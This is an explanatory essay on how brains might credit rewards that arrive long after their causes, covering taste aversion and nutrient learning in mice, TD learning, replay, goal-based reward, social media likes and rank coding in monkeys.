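An animal may have eaten several things before it falls ill, so even if it blames only tastes, it still has to choose among them. Animals readily learn to avoid a new flavour after one illness, but not a flavour they already know to be safe. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, used this difference to study how the brain links a flavour to an illness that comes later. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and which the others had drunk on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after the drink, an injection of lithium chloride made the mice ill. In a test two days later, the mice that had found the drink new avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

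The researchers then mapped Fos, the marker of neural activity used in the salt-lever study, across the whole brain. They used separate groups of mice to measure it after drinking, during the illness and when the mice tasted the flavour again. After drinking, the new flavour activated the amygdala and the taste cortex more than the familiar one did, while the familiar one activated other regions more, most strongly the lateral septum. When the researchers artificially activated the lateral septum while mice drank something new, the mice failed to learn the aversion.

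During the illness, the overall balance of brain activation shifted towards the mice that had drunk the new flavour, although all the mice had received the same injection. Of the 130 regions analysed, only a group of 12 in the amygdala responded more in the new-flavour mice at all three stages. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala, which receives signals of illness from the brainstem.

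Fos labelling can't track a single neuron from the meal to the illness. The flavour's neurons might have kept firing the whole time, the illness might have reactivated them, or it might have activated different neurons that joined the memory later. To separate these possibilities, Zimmerman and colleagues implanted probes in the central amygdala and recorded from the same neurons throughout. Mice drank a new flavour from one spout and water from another, then moved to a different chamber so that the surroundings could not account for any later activity.

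The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons, while water activated 11 per cent. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so continued firing could not explain how the flavour was linked to later illness. After the half-hour delay, the researchers used light to stimulate the brainstem's illness neurons in three-second bursts. Each burst reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour but had little effect on those that had responded to water. Lithium also preferentially reactivated the flavour neurons, but it did not do so preferentially in mice whose illness neurons the researchers had destroyed.

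The next day, the flavour neurons that had responded most to the bursts reacted more strongly to the flavour than before. In mice that drank a new flavour for three days without falling ill, the response shrank.

If this reactivation drives learning, the flavour's neurons don't have to stay active through the delay. This would also fit Byrnes's rule that credit goes to whatever thought is active when a signal arrives, because the illness signal itself reactivates the flavour's neurons.

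The evidence that the illness neurons cause learning is strong. Stimulating them caused an aversion to a new drink taken half an hour earlier, without lithium, and destroying them impaired learning from lithium. Silencing their connections to the central amygdala during the illness weakened the aversion but did not abolish it, so other routes must contribute.

None of these manipulations isolates the effect of reactivation. The manipulated neurons also carry the illness signal, so they could make the mouse learn to avoid the drink while reactivating the flavour neurons only as a side effect. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that reactivation may support learning. They also leave open how specific it is, because their mice had to tell one new flavour from familiar water, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen after two new foods.

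### A chemical mark

Something must make the flavour's neurons more responsive than their neighbours when the illness comes. Zimmerman and colleagues found that the activity of an enzyme, PKA, in the central amygdala rose for tens of seconds when mice drank a new flavour and barely changed when they drank a familiar one. They suggest that PKA starts slower chemical changes that make the neurons easier to excite, which would be a form of eligibility trace, but they did not measure those changes.

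Earlier researchers had looked for a long-lasting mark in the insular cortex, the part of the cortex that processes taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, concluded that a new taste leaves two traces in rats, a strong one that lasts about three hours and a weak one that lasts up to eight but can't form without the strong one. Only the strong trace depends on a particular chain of molecules in the insular cortex, including receptors for the chemical messenger glutamate.

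These durations fit the behaviour far better than a trace that fades within seconds. They also imply that an aversion learned over six hours would depend only on the weak trace. *Cortico-amygdala interaction determines the insular cortical neurons involved in taste memory retrieval* (Abe, Kuroda and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's earlier finding that levels of the protein CREB determine which neurons in the insular cortex store the aversion. PKA activates CREB, so the marks in the two regions may share some chemistry.

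The flavour may leave a mark on connections between neurons that lets the illness signal change them later, without the flavour's neurons firing again. Alternatively, those neurons may need to fire again, with the mark only selecting which ones do. An experimenter could silence only the flavour neurons in the central amygdala while a mouse was ill, leaving any mark in the insular cortex intact. If an aversion still formed, that would be evidence that reactivation in the amygdala is unnecessary.

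### Flavours that bring calories

Pay and praise are rewards, so a mechanism that works only for illness would not explain how people come to want them. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) studied delayed reward from food in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*. Mice licked two flavoured drinks. Licking one sent sugar into the stomach through a tube, and licking the other sent water. Over six days, preference for the sugar-paired flavour rose from 35 to 81 per cent. When the researchers silenced the midbrain dopamine neurons throughout training, preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. Silencing these neurons did not affect how the mice learned to avoid a flavour paired with lithium.

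Nutrients in the gut released dopamine mainly in the front of the basolateral amygdala, next to the central amygdala, and more on the left side than on the right. They released none in the measured parts of the striatum. The release began about 48 seconds after a liquid meal started to enter the stomach and continued for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. Triggering dopamine release at this amygdala site 20 seconds after mice tasted a flavour led them to prefer that flavour, but triggering it in the striatum did not.

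This pathway doesn't seem to support learning across long delays. In Grove and colleagues' pilot tests, mice did not learn to prefer a flavour when the nutrients arrived separately from it. In an ordinary meal the two often overlap, because the animal is still eating when the first nutrients reach the gut. Zimmerman and colleagues speculate that nutrients might reactivate the brain's representation of a recent flavour, as illness does. The pilot result is preliminary evidence against this.

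Learning from nutrients is also restricted to certain cues. Animals learn to lick a flavoured drink to get nutrients delivered straight into the stomach, but they don't learn to press a lever for them.

People can also learn to eat more of a flavour that comes with calories, sometimes without reporting any more pleasure from it. Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, gave 52 healthy volunteers two yogurts with different flavours. One contained about 100 kilocalories of maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate, and the other a thickener with almost no calories. In separate tests, tasters could not reliably tell the two mixtures apart. The volunteers ate each yogurt at home on two days. Afterwards they ate relatively more of the flavour paired with calories, but did not rate it as more pleasant.

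The effect appeared only in the 28 people who had not favoured that flavour at the start. A later study of 61 people, including patients before and after weight-loss surgery, also found a change in intake but not in pleasantness. The researchers in that study always added the calories to the flavour each person had eaten less of, so some of the increase could have occurred because unusually low first measurements tend to be followed by more typical ones. This explanation is less likely for the first study, because it assigned the flavours at random and preference did not fall among the people who started with a high one.

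If money works the same way, people could learn to work harder for it without enjoying it more, and asking them how much they enjoy it would miss part of what they have learned.

### Why ideas are harder to credit

Restricting the learning to taste works because nausea often comes from something the animal has swallowed. Genes can produce this restriction without specifying any particular food if they route illness signals to a part of the brain that also receives tastes. Garcia and colleagues similarly wrote in 1968 that effective learning apparently depends on taste and illness signals converging in the brain.

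Nobody knows of a similar restriction for ideas. Suppose someone gets a bonus in April for a project they finished in March. If they have one thought every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, they have about 170,000 thoughts in the month between. A trace that decays slowly enough to last the month would spread credit for the bonus over all of them, and the project would get no more credit than an unrelated event the following week, such as a trip to the dentist.

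Neither of the filters that work for flavours would help much. For pay to reinforce only thoughts about work, genes would have to specify which thoughts those are, which brings back the symbol grounding problem. Genes could perhaps narrow the possible causes of admiration by linking signals from other people to the areas of cortex that tend to learn about people, but that would still leave everything the person had recently thought about anyone. A preference for new causes would often select the wrong one, because most pay comes from a job the person has done for years.

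Remembering the project when the bonus arrives might help a person link the two, as reactivating a flavour's representation during illness helps a mouse link the flavour to the illness. But a built-in connection lets illness reactivate the flavour in mice, whereas a bonus would bring the project to mind only if the person already knew or guessed that the two were connected.

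## Ideas credited with rewards that come much later

Suppose a student decides in September to study every evening, and about 100 days later a teacher praises her exam results. As with the April bonus, she has had countless other thoughts in between, yet many people do come to like the idea of studying. The example works whether praise is an inborn reward or a learned one, as long as it produces a signal the brain can learn from.

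### Whatever thought is active

Byrnes's rule credits whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. When the teacher praises her, the student is probably thinking about the teacher, the results sheet and perhaps the scarf she wore to the exam. If the signal is 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and all weights start at 0, each of these three concepts gains 0.2 and "studying" stays at 0. If the same scene repeats every term, the three weights rise together until each reaches a third. Their sum then predicts the praise perfectly, and learning stops. The student would look forward to results day and feel attached to her scarf, but be no keener to study. The scarf would lose its share only if she also wore it on days without praise.

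Byrnes accepts that credit can go to the wrong idea in this way. He says that someone who wins a prize may credit their lucky underwear, and he retells a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who was coming down with flu on a date and mistook the butterflies in her stomach for love.

He qualifies the rule in several ways. One is that a predictor can credit only the concepts that reach it. If the predictor for nausea gets input about tastes but not sounds, that would explain Garcia and Koelling's results with rats. Similarly, a predictor for praise that got its input mainly from areas of cortex concerned with people could not credit the scarf or an evening alone at a desk.

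Attention also has to move to the cause before the learning happens, as with the man daydreaming in the cellar. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly manages this. The shift doesn't help the student, because the praise draws her attention to the teacher and away from September.

The last qualification is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit, as in blocking. Suppose the student is thinking about her studying when the praise comes, but the sight of this teacher, who praises everyone, already predicts praise with a weight of 0.9. The prediction error is only 0.1, so the weight of "studying" rises by 0.02. It would rise by 0.2 if the same praise came from a teacher who had never praised her. On this account, students learn less about what earned the praise when it comes from a teacher who praises everyone.

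### Passing the value back through the steps

In TD learning, the student can come to value her decision to study without thinking back to September when the praise comes. Value would pass from the praise to results day, then to the exam, the practice exam, the evenings of study and finally the decision. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount, the first praise raises only the value of results day. The decision first gains value at the fifth praise, and only about 0.03 of the praise's value. If she is praised once a term, that would take nearly two school years.

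Discounting makes this worse. For half the value of the praise to survive 100 days, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99999992 per second, against the 0.53 that Campbell and colleagues estimated in mice. More of the value could survive if the brain discounted by the number of events instead of the time between them. With five situations in the chain and a factor of 0.9 per event, the decision would be worth about 0.66 times as much as the praise. There is good evidence for stepwise learning over seconds, such as the dopamine peak that Amo and colleagues saw moving back towards the odour, but nobody has observed the equivalent over months.

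Charles Gallistel and Timothy Shahan, the psychologist who argued that learned cues may work only as signposts, reject the idea that length of delay is what matters. In *Time-scale invariant contingency yields one-shot reinforcement learning despite extremely long delays* (Gallistel and Shahan, 2024), they argue that learning depends on how much an action reveals about the timing of a reward, and that models of learning have neglected measured intervals. If rewards come on average every C seconds, and the next one comes T seconds after a particular event, the event is worth

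information = log₂(C / T)

The units of time cancel, so only the ratio C/T matters. The published reviews of *Information, certainty, and learning* give the example that animals should learn about a 10-second cue with 90-second gaps between trials as fast as about a 100-second cue with 900-second gaps, because C/T is 10 in both cases. With a fixed discount of 0.9 per second, the start of the short cue would have 35 per cent of the reward's value and the start of the long one 0.003 per cent.

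If the student gets such praise about once every 400 days, and it comes 100 days after her decision, the ratio is 4 and the decision carries 2 bits of information. The ratio and the information are the same for a rat that gets food every 40 seconds and pressed a lever 10 seconds before the food came.

This removes the objection that 100 days is too long, but it helps less with the number of earlier events that could have led to the reward. A rat in a bare chamber does very few things that could have brought the food. A student does many, and a trip to the dentist in the same week of September has the same ratio as her studying and so the same 2 bits. Over several terms the dentist would drop out as a candidate, because praise would follow the terms when she studied, whether or not she had seen a dentist. But her brain would have to store the times of both events for months before there was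 any evidence that either mattered.

### Bringing September back

If the student remembers her evenings at the desk while the teacher is praising her, the active-thought rule can credit those evenings directly, and value doesn't have to be passed back through the 100 days. Byrnes mentions in passing that credit assignment probably continues during recall.

Words may help people credit a late reward to its earlier cause, much as the built-in link between illness and flavour helps mice connect sickness with something they tasted earlier. If a teacher says "all those evenings paid off", studying comes to mind at the moment of praise and gains value, whereas "you're so clever" adds value to being clever. If so, two students with the same results and the same amount of praise should differ in how attractive they later find studying, depending on what the praise was for. A student who chooses by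 planning might behave the same way at first, because she also learns from the teacher's words what earns praise. But stored value should persist after that reason is gone, for instance when the student has left school and nobody marks her work.

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), a preprint that Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) published in final form a year later, turns recall into a learning algorithm for artificial agents. The agent stores what it meets in a memory and looks up entries as it needs them. When it looks up an earlier moment m, the algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, credits that moment with value from the present. In simplified form:

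reward at m becomes r(m) + a × V(now)

The number a reflects how strongly the agent attended to the memory. If the student's situation is now worth 1 and a is 0.9, the September evening counts as if it had brought an immediate reward of 0.9. Ordinary TD learning can then pass value to the minutes before it, such as when she put her phone away. Simple recall under Byrnes's rule would credit only what she remembered.

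Hung and colleagues' agents solved tasks with delays that defeat existing methods, although the researchers concede in their preprint that the algorithm has "heuristic elements". The result shows that recall can assign credit across long delays when the agent recalls the right thing. It doesn't show that brains work this way, and Hung and colleagues say only that the method might inspire models in neuroscience. One difference is that a program can alter its record of past rewards before it learns from them, whereas a brain can change only its present connections. The brain would have to bring the September evening back to mind in some form and learn from it as though the reward had just arrived.

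### Replay

Brains spontaneously reactivate past experience. When a rat pauses or sleeps, neurons in its hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, replay the sequence in which they fired as the rat ran a path. The replay is much faster than the run and can go forwards or backwards. Sleep Review reports a study in which a larger reward increased backward replay but not forward replay.

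Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out in 2018 which memories an animal ought to replay to get the most reward later. In their theory, replaying a remembered step updates its value much as living through it again would:

value of the remembered action = r + γ × V(the situation that followed)

Backward replay speeds this up. If the student's brain replayed her term in reverse after the praise, one pass could set the value of results day to 1, the exam to 0.9, the practice exam to 0.81, the evenings to 0.73 and the decision to 0.66. Without replay, learning these values would take many terms.

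This still assumes a discount for each event. If the brain discounted by the time replay takes instead of the time that originally passed, a delay of months would hardly matter. Replaying four steps at 160 milliseconds each, the speed of one kind of human replay, takes 0.64 seconds. Even with the mouse discount factor of 0.53 per second, two-thirds of the value would remain. Nobody has shown that discounting works this way during replay.

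Mattar and Daw rank memories by the product of two quantities. *Gain* is how much more reward the animal would get on each visit to a situation if it updated its value there, and *need* is how often it expects to be in that situation again, with earlier visits counting for more. Suppose the student could replay one of two decisions. The first is which course to take, where a better choice would bring 1 more unit of reward but which comes up once. The second is whether to study this evening, where a better choice would bring 0.1 more but which comes up 60 times. Ignoring discounting, the products are 1 and 6, so she should replay the evening decision. If she already studies every evening, an update that makes studying look even better gains her nothing, and the theory predicts little replay of that decision.

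In simulations of a track and a small maze, agents that replayed memories in this order found the reward in fewer steps than agents that replayed at random or not at all. As in rats, their replays tended to run backwards after an unexpected reward and forwards before a run. The theory describes which memories are best to replay but does not explain how a brain could find them, since the brain would have to know the gain from an update before making it.

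Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning*, looked for this kind of replay in people. *Neural Replay in Representation, Learning and Planning* (Liu, 2020), a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the study, gives the design in detail. On each of 300 trials, the 29 participants included in the analysis began at one of three starting points and chose between two paths of three pictures each. From every starting point, one path led to outcome X and the other to outcome Y. Each outcome paid either a pound or nothing, and its probability of paying drifted over time.

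A win at X should therefore make the paths to X from the other two starting points look better, even though the participant has not just taken them. Participants did learn this, since after a win they were about as likely to choose the same outcome from a different starting point as from the same one.

Throughout, a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. The researchers had trained a program on these recordings to tell which of the 18 pictures a person was seeing, and it was right 47 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance. They then applied it to the seconds after each outcome appeared, when the pictures were off the screen. Traces of the pictures appeared in reverse order, about 160 milliseconds apart, mainly from the paths the person had not taken. A faster replay of the path just taken ran forward, in steps of 30 milliseconds.

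In the thesis version, the estimated learning rate for an untaken path was 0.70 with this slower replay and 0.61 without it. A win worth 1 would therefore raise the value of a path from 0.5 to 0.85 with replay and to about 0.81 without. The effect is modest, and people evidently learned a good deal even when the scanner detected no replay. The brain also replayed an untaken path more when it had the higher product of gain and need, as the theory predicts, but neither gain nor need predicted replay by itself.

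The participants had learned which pictures led where in a long training phase, so replay could pass value along links they already knew, whereas part of the student's problem is finding out which of her actions mattered. The whole sequence from choice to outcome also took seconds. The study found a correlation between replay and learning, but did not test whether disrupting replay impaired learning.

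Other researchers have questioned what the replay is for. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* simulates Liu and colleagues' task with a model in which a memory reactivates others that share its context, and reward only makes an experience easier to store. After rest, the model favoured the paths to the rewarded outcome without calculating a value and passing it back. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* reports that people about to choose replayed their current surroundings more when planning would help them. After a reward, they replayed the task's other environment more the longer they had been away from it, perhaps to keep the memory of it from fading.

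*Human hippocampal ripples prioritise model-based learning*, a preprint, supports the value account with recordings from inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy. After each reward, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, called ripples, signalled which untaken path was most worth updating. Patients whose ripples were more closely timed with activity at the front of the cortex made better use of the task's structure. These results agree with Liu and colleagues on which paths take priority, but not clearly on the mechanism. In the thesis, ripple-like activity accompanied the fast replay of the path just taken and not the slow replay of the other paths, though sensors outside the head may have missed some ripples.

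Stepwise value, recall, replay and value transport make different predictions about the student:

| How the gap closes | After a single praise | If she has forgotten her evenings of study | If the teacher credits her cleverness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passes back step by step | Only results day gains | Studying still gains over repeated terms | No effect on studying |
| She recalls studying during the praise | Studying gains at once | Studying gains nothing | Being clever gains instead |
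| Her brain replays the term afterwards | Studying gains during a pause or rest | Studying gains nothing | Little effect, if she knows that studying led to the result |
| Value moves to the remembered evening | The evening gains, then the minutes before it | Studying gains nothing | Value moves to whatever the words call up |

### Goals that pay at once

If the student sets herself the goal of finishing a chapter tonight, reaching that goal might itself act as a reward, and she would wait an hour or two for that reward instead of until December.

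McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether an outcome with no history of reward can act as a reward. People learned which actions to choose either from familiar learned rewards or from new abstract images that the instructions had made the goal. The images substituted for rewards and produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, a preprint of the work, reports that people learned similarly in both conditions. Learning from goals, in particular, correlated with performance on a separate test of executive function, roughly the ability to hold a purpose in mind and act on it.

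This is a problem for any theory in which a thing can reinforce learning only if it has preceded a primary reward, directly or through other things. The images had never preceded a reward. Participants probably cared about them because they wanted to do the task well, a wish that may have been rewarded many times before. The experiment therefore shows that people can come to value an arbitrary thing within minutes, but not where that value comes from. A follow-up could offer the participants the same images a week later, with no goal attached, and test whether anyone still worked for them.

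Goals can also change which option counts as good. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people sometimes to pick the best option from a set and sometimes the worst. Choices and brain activity mostly followed how well an option fitted the current goal, with separate, weaker signs of how rewarding it was. In most earlier experiments the most rewarding option was always the one to pick, so the effects of goal fit and reward could not be separated. Brain scans that show similar activity when people expect money and when they expect juice could have the same problem, since the participants were presumably trying to get both.

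*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people are in one of two states: choosing a goal, when they weigh its costs and benefits carefully, or pursuing it, when progress towards it dominates what they find rewarding. On this theory, the distant praise needs to influence the student only in September, when she is choosing, and each finished chapter keeps her going after that. The theory would also explain why people complete projects they would no longer start.

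None of this explains how the student comes to have the goal in the first place. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, treat goals as summaries that a learner extracts from its rewards. In the simplest form of their equation,

reward = −(goal − outcome)²

Suppose a teacher's reactions to essays of one, two and three thousand words are worth −1, 0 and −1. A learner that fits the equation to these reactions will find a goal of two thousand words, although nobody has stated it. In one of Rolf and Asada's simulations, an agent rewarded only for looking at eye-catching things developed goals that stood for objects to reach, along with a way of detecting its own hand. Rolf and Asada also prove that any reward function can be rewritten in this form. This makes the method general, but it also means that finding a hidden goal in someone's behaviour is not evidence that their brain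 represents one.

Peter Dayan suggests another source of early reward. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), he proposes that the pleasure of a thing is a quick, provisional estimate of its worth in the long run, which the brain can cancel later. A sweet taste arrives well before the calories it usually signals. Dayan connects this with a technique from machine learning called *potential-based shaping*, in which the learner gets a draft of the reward early and pays it back later:

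signal = r + γ × draft(next) − draft(now)

Suppose solving a hard problem in September gives the student pleasure worth 0.5 in anticipation of later praise, and ignore discounting. The signal that evening is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. When praise worth 1 arrives in December, the signal is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The total is 1, the same as it would have been without the early pleasure. If no praise comes, she gets 0.5 and then −0.5, for a total of 0. Because the early pleasure is always subtracted later, it doesn't change which course of action is best in the end, but when praise does come, she gets half of the signal on the evening she solves the problem.

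The −0.5 correction has the same problem as the praise, though, because it arrives 100 days late. Under the active-thought rule, it would attach to whatever she was thinking about then, probably the disappointing results sheet. Studying would keep its early 0.5 even if it never led to praise. This might be one way that a means becomes an end, and it would require only that the correction attach to the wrong idea. Dayan's proposal is a theory, and the step from sweet tastes to the pleasure of solving a problem is an extension of it.

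### Being told

Words may be able to bring studying to mind during praise, but Byrnes doubts that they do much to make it attractive before any praise has come. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would give him very intense feelings, imagining taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. He concludes that direct experience changes what feels attractive and that reading hardly does, which he says is why people become addicted after using cocaine and not after reading about it.

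The experiments on goals look like counter-evidence, because one instruction made a meaningless image rewarding at once, and another made the worst option the one that people's brains responded to.

Byrnes's theory allows for this, because words can activate concepts that already have weight, as with the ten-dollar chip and the friend's warning about a spider. The concept of "doing the task well" may have gained its weight at school. In this theory, hearsay works whenever it links a new thing to something the person already wants, and experience is needed only to give weight to a concept that has none.

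But on this reading, cocaine should attract Byrnes. "Intense pleasure" must have a large positive weight in anyone who has felt some, and reading that cocaine produces it links the two. He could reply that the pleasure he reads about stays vague, so the concept is only faintly active. Or the thought may also activate "addiction" and "arrest", whose negative weights cancel the attraction. Someone who reports feeling almost nothing can't tell by introspection whether positive and negative weights are canceling or neither is present. People also often first take cocaine after hearing from friends what it was like. Hearsay was apparently enough to get some of them to try it, though not to make them addicted.

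A narrower claim is easier to defend, that instruction can quickly direct a want but builds little lasting value of its own. If the student already likes praise, a parent's promise that studying will bring it should be enough to get her to the desk. Whether the idea of studying then becomes attractive in itself would depend on what happens at the desk and what she is thinking when the praise arrives.

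An experiment could compare learning from experience with being told. One group would learn over many trials that a symbol comes before praise, and another would be told so. The groups would be matched at the start for how hard they worked to see the symbol. The experimenter would then tell everyone that the symbol no longer means anything. If Byrnes is right, the group that was told should stop working for it almost immediately, while the group that learned from experience should continue for a while despite knowing that it is pointless.

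## People and monkeys rewarded by regard and rank

The student who was praised in December could come to like studying in either case, whether praise was an inborn reward or a learned one. But the difference matters for praise itself, because an inborn reward should keep motivating people after it stops bringing them anything else. The same is true of rank and admiration.

Researchers have used the term "social reward" for many different things. *Defining Social Reward* (Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues) reviewed 384 experiments that used the term, covering 42,118 people and animals. In human studies it can mean a smile, an attractive face, a sign of approval or the chance to share something personal, while in rodent studies it tends to mean play, grooming or huddling. Human studies also rely heavily on pictures, whereas animal studies let real animals meet. An experiment that scans people's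 brains as they look at a photograph of a smile may therefore have little in common with one in which a mouse presses a lever to reach a companion.

Researchers in these studies also disagree about which social rewards are primary. Some think all of them are learned early in life, because other people provide food and shelter. Others think babies are born preferring happy faces and gentle touch. Being admired is harder to classify than any of these, because it depends on what somebody else thinks of you.

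### Praise and money in the scanner

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people while they won money and while they learned that others thought well of them. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum. The researchers saw this as support for a "common neural currency", a single scale on which the brain values different kinds of reward. A press release from their institute, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences (*Praise = money?*, 2008), linked the result to a theory that people are nice to others for the sake of their reputation, much as they work for a salary. The result fits that theory but does not test it, because the study compared responses to two rewards and did not examine why people are kind.

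Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, discuss the praise study alongside one by Zink and colleagues, in the same issue of the journal, that found a similar striatal signal for status. Lin (2012), in *Neural and Behavioral Investigations of Social Reward Processing*, had people learn from either smiling and frowning faces or gains and losses of money, and also found substantial overlap between the brain responses to the two.

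In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, participants saw words that they believed other people had used to describe them. The researchers sorted the words by how desirable each participant later rated them. Participants' nucleus accumbens response to gains in their own reputation, compared with gains in other people's, predicted how much they used social media. People who enjoy approval may be drawn to social media, or years of collecting likes may have strengthened the response.

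Like the overlaps between money and juice, these overlaps would appear whether praise is an inborn reward or a learned one. For adult participants, approval has come before treats, help and company since early childhood, so it has had plenty of time to gain value through learning.

In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people lay in neighbouring scanners, did the same estimation task at the same time and earned money for correct answers. One person's earnings affected the response in the other's lower striatum. If people wanted money only for what it buys, a stranger's pay should make no difference. Perhaps the brain has an inborn reward for being ahead, or people have learned that getting less than others often leads to something worse, or they use the other person's pay to judge how well they are doing.

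### Posting for likes

Brain scans show a response to approval, but not whether people change their behavior to get more of it. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on discussion sites about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where fewer people post to make money.

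The researchers treated posting like lever pressing by a rat that can press whenever it likes. Their model has two costs that pull in opposite directions. Posting again soon takes more effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. For a gap of τ days between posts, the total cost in the simplest version is

cost = C / τ + R × τ

where C is how much the person minds the effort and R is the average reward per day. The cost is lowest when τ is the square root of C/R. With C = 4 and R = 1, the best gap is two days. If R rises to 4, it falls to one day. So people should post more often when they have recently been getting more likes.

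On Instagram, people waited about 18 per cent less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated rate of reward from likes was high than when it was low. On the other three sites, the wait was 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter. The reward-learning model fitted about 70 per cent of Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. Lindström and colleagues sorted all the users into four groups by how they learned, and one group barely responded to likes.

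The simple formula predicts that a 1 per cent rise in the reward rate will shorten the gap between posts by 0.5 per cent. The measured reduction was 0.34 per cent on Instagram and between 0.18 and 0.41 per cent elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the full model adjusts the gap gradually after each post.

Something else could cause both the likes and the posts. A person on holiday, for example, has more to photograph and may take better pictures. To rule this out, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Participants took about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce. This modest effect shows that likes can change how often people post.

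A newer analysis suggests that likes only partly explain how often people post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a habit of keeping to one's recent pace, and they fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. For example, if someone has recently posted every two days, likes favour posting every day, and habit has a weight of 80 per cent, the model predicts a gap of 1.8 days.

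The people who posted most often had the strongest habits. Younger people and women responded more to likes, while older people and men relied more on habit. Turner and colleagues also found that people tended to post again sooner after a post did better than expected. Simulated users without reward learning did not do this, so habit alone can't explain the data. The effect was stronger in real users than in simulated users that combined habit with reward learning, which suggests that the combined models underestimate how much people learn from likes.

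Both studies define a like as the reward and test whether people learn from it, so they can't show why likes are rewarding. A person could post more after getting many likes because of an inborn reward for approval, because likes have stored value, or because an audience helps them sell something. Lindström and colleagues name self-expression and building relationships as other motives for posting.

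### Learning who outranks whom

A person who wants a higher rank must first know who ranks where. Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016), in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning*, studied how 28 people learned the hierarchies of two fictitious nine-person companies, one that included the participant and one that included the participant's close friend. In training, participants saw two people with adjacent ranks, guessed which had more power and found out whether they were right. They were then tested on pairs further apart in rank, without feedback.

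Simple value learning can't solve this task. In training, the fifth-ranked person wins against the sixth and loses to the fourth, so choosing that person is right half the time. The same is true of everyone from second to eighth. A Rescorla–Wagner rule would give all seven a value of about 0.5, so it could not rank the fourth above the sixth.

One solution is to borrow from chess ratings, where the reward for winning depends on the opponent:

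winner's gain = k × (1 − the chance of winning that the ratings gave)

If the two players had equal ratings, the winner gains half of k. If the ratings gave the winner a 90 per cent chance of winning, the gain is only a tenth of k. A player therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than by beating a weak one, and the ratings gradually spread out into the right order.

A second model keeps many guesses, each covering the power of all nine people, and gives more weight to those that fit the results so far. When the fourth person beats the fifth, it can also change its estimate for the sixth, who isn't on the screen, while the chess-style model changes its estimates only for the two people shown. The second model fitted choices better than the chess-style model in 22 participants for their own company and in 23 for their friend's. Its advantage came mostly from the first half of training,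 when people were still unsure of the order.

Scans during the tests showed activity in the amygdala and hippocampus that followed the difference in power between the two people. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was specifically involved in updating the participant's own hierarchy. Kumaran's earlier study, *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, compared a group of men with a group of planets, according to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*. The hippocampus handled both hierarchies, while the amygdala seemed specialised for social ones.

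The brain therefore seems able to learn rank as part of its world model without attaching value to it. Participants learned their own company's order no better than their friend's, and they could do nothing to raise their own position. The experiment explains how people learn that a colleague outranks them, but it does not explain why this bothers them.

### Rank and juice in the monkey brain

Monkeys in a stable group have ranks with real consequences. Researchers recorded from 517 neurons in the amygdala and two frontal areas of two rhesus monkeys that had lived in the same group of ten for over five years. The monkeys looked at the faces of eight groupmates, and at three abstract patterns that signaled no liquid, one drop or two drops. Every face was followed by one drop, so in this task a groupmate's rank did not affect how much the monkey got to drink.

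About 31 per cent of the amygdala neurons responded differently according to the rank of the face, compared with 17 and 6 per cent in the two frontal areas. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from the amygdala's activity whether the monkey was looking at the two-drop pattern or the pattern that brought nothing. Without any training on faces, the program could also tell the top-ranked monkey from the bottom-ranked one, classing the dominant face with the large reward. It did little better than chance at telling apart two monkeys in the middle of the hierarchy.

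The same population of neurons carries information about both rank and expected reward, as you would expect if monkeys learn the value of a groupmate much as they learn the value of a pattern. Learning certainly plays a part, because the monkeys' eye movements differed between dominant and submissive faces only when they knew the animals.

But a few hundred milliseconds after the face appeared, the relationship reversed, and the program treated the submissive face like the large reward. Different groups of neurons contributed at the two times. A dominant monkey can protect or attack, so its face may predict both good and bad outcomes. The result concerns other monkeys' ranks, so a monkey that responds to a dominant face as it does to juice might want to be near that animal, or to keep track of it, without wanting to take its place.

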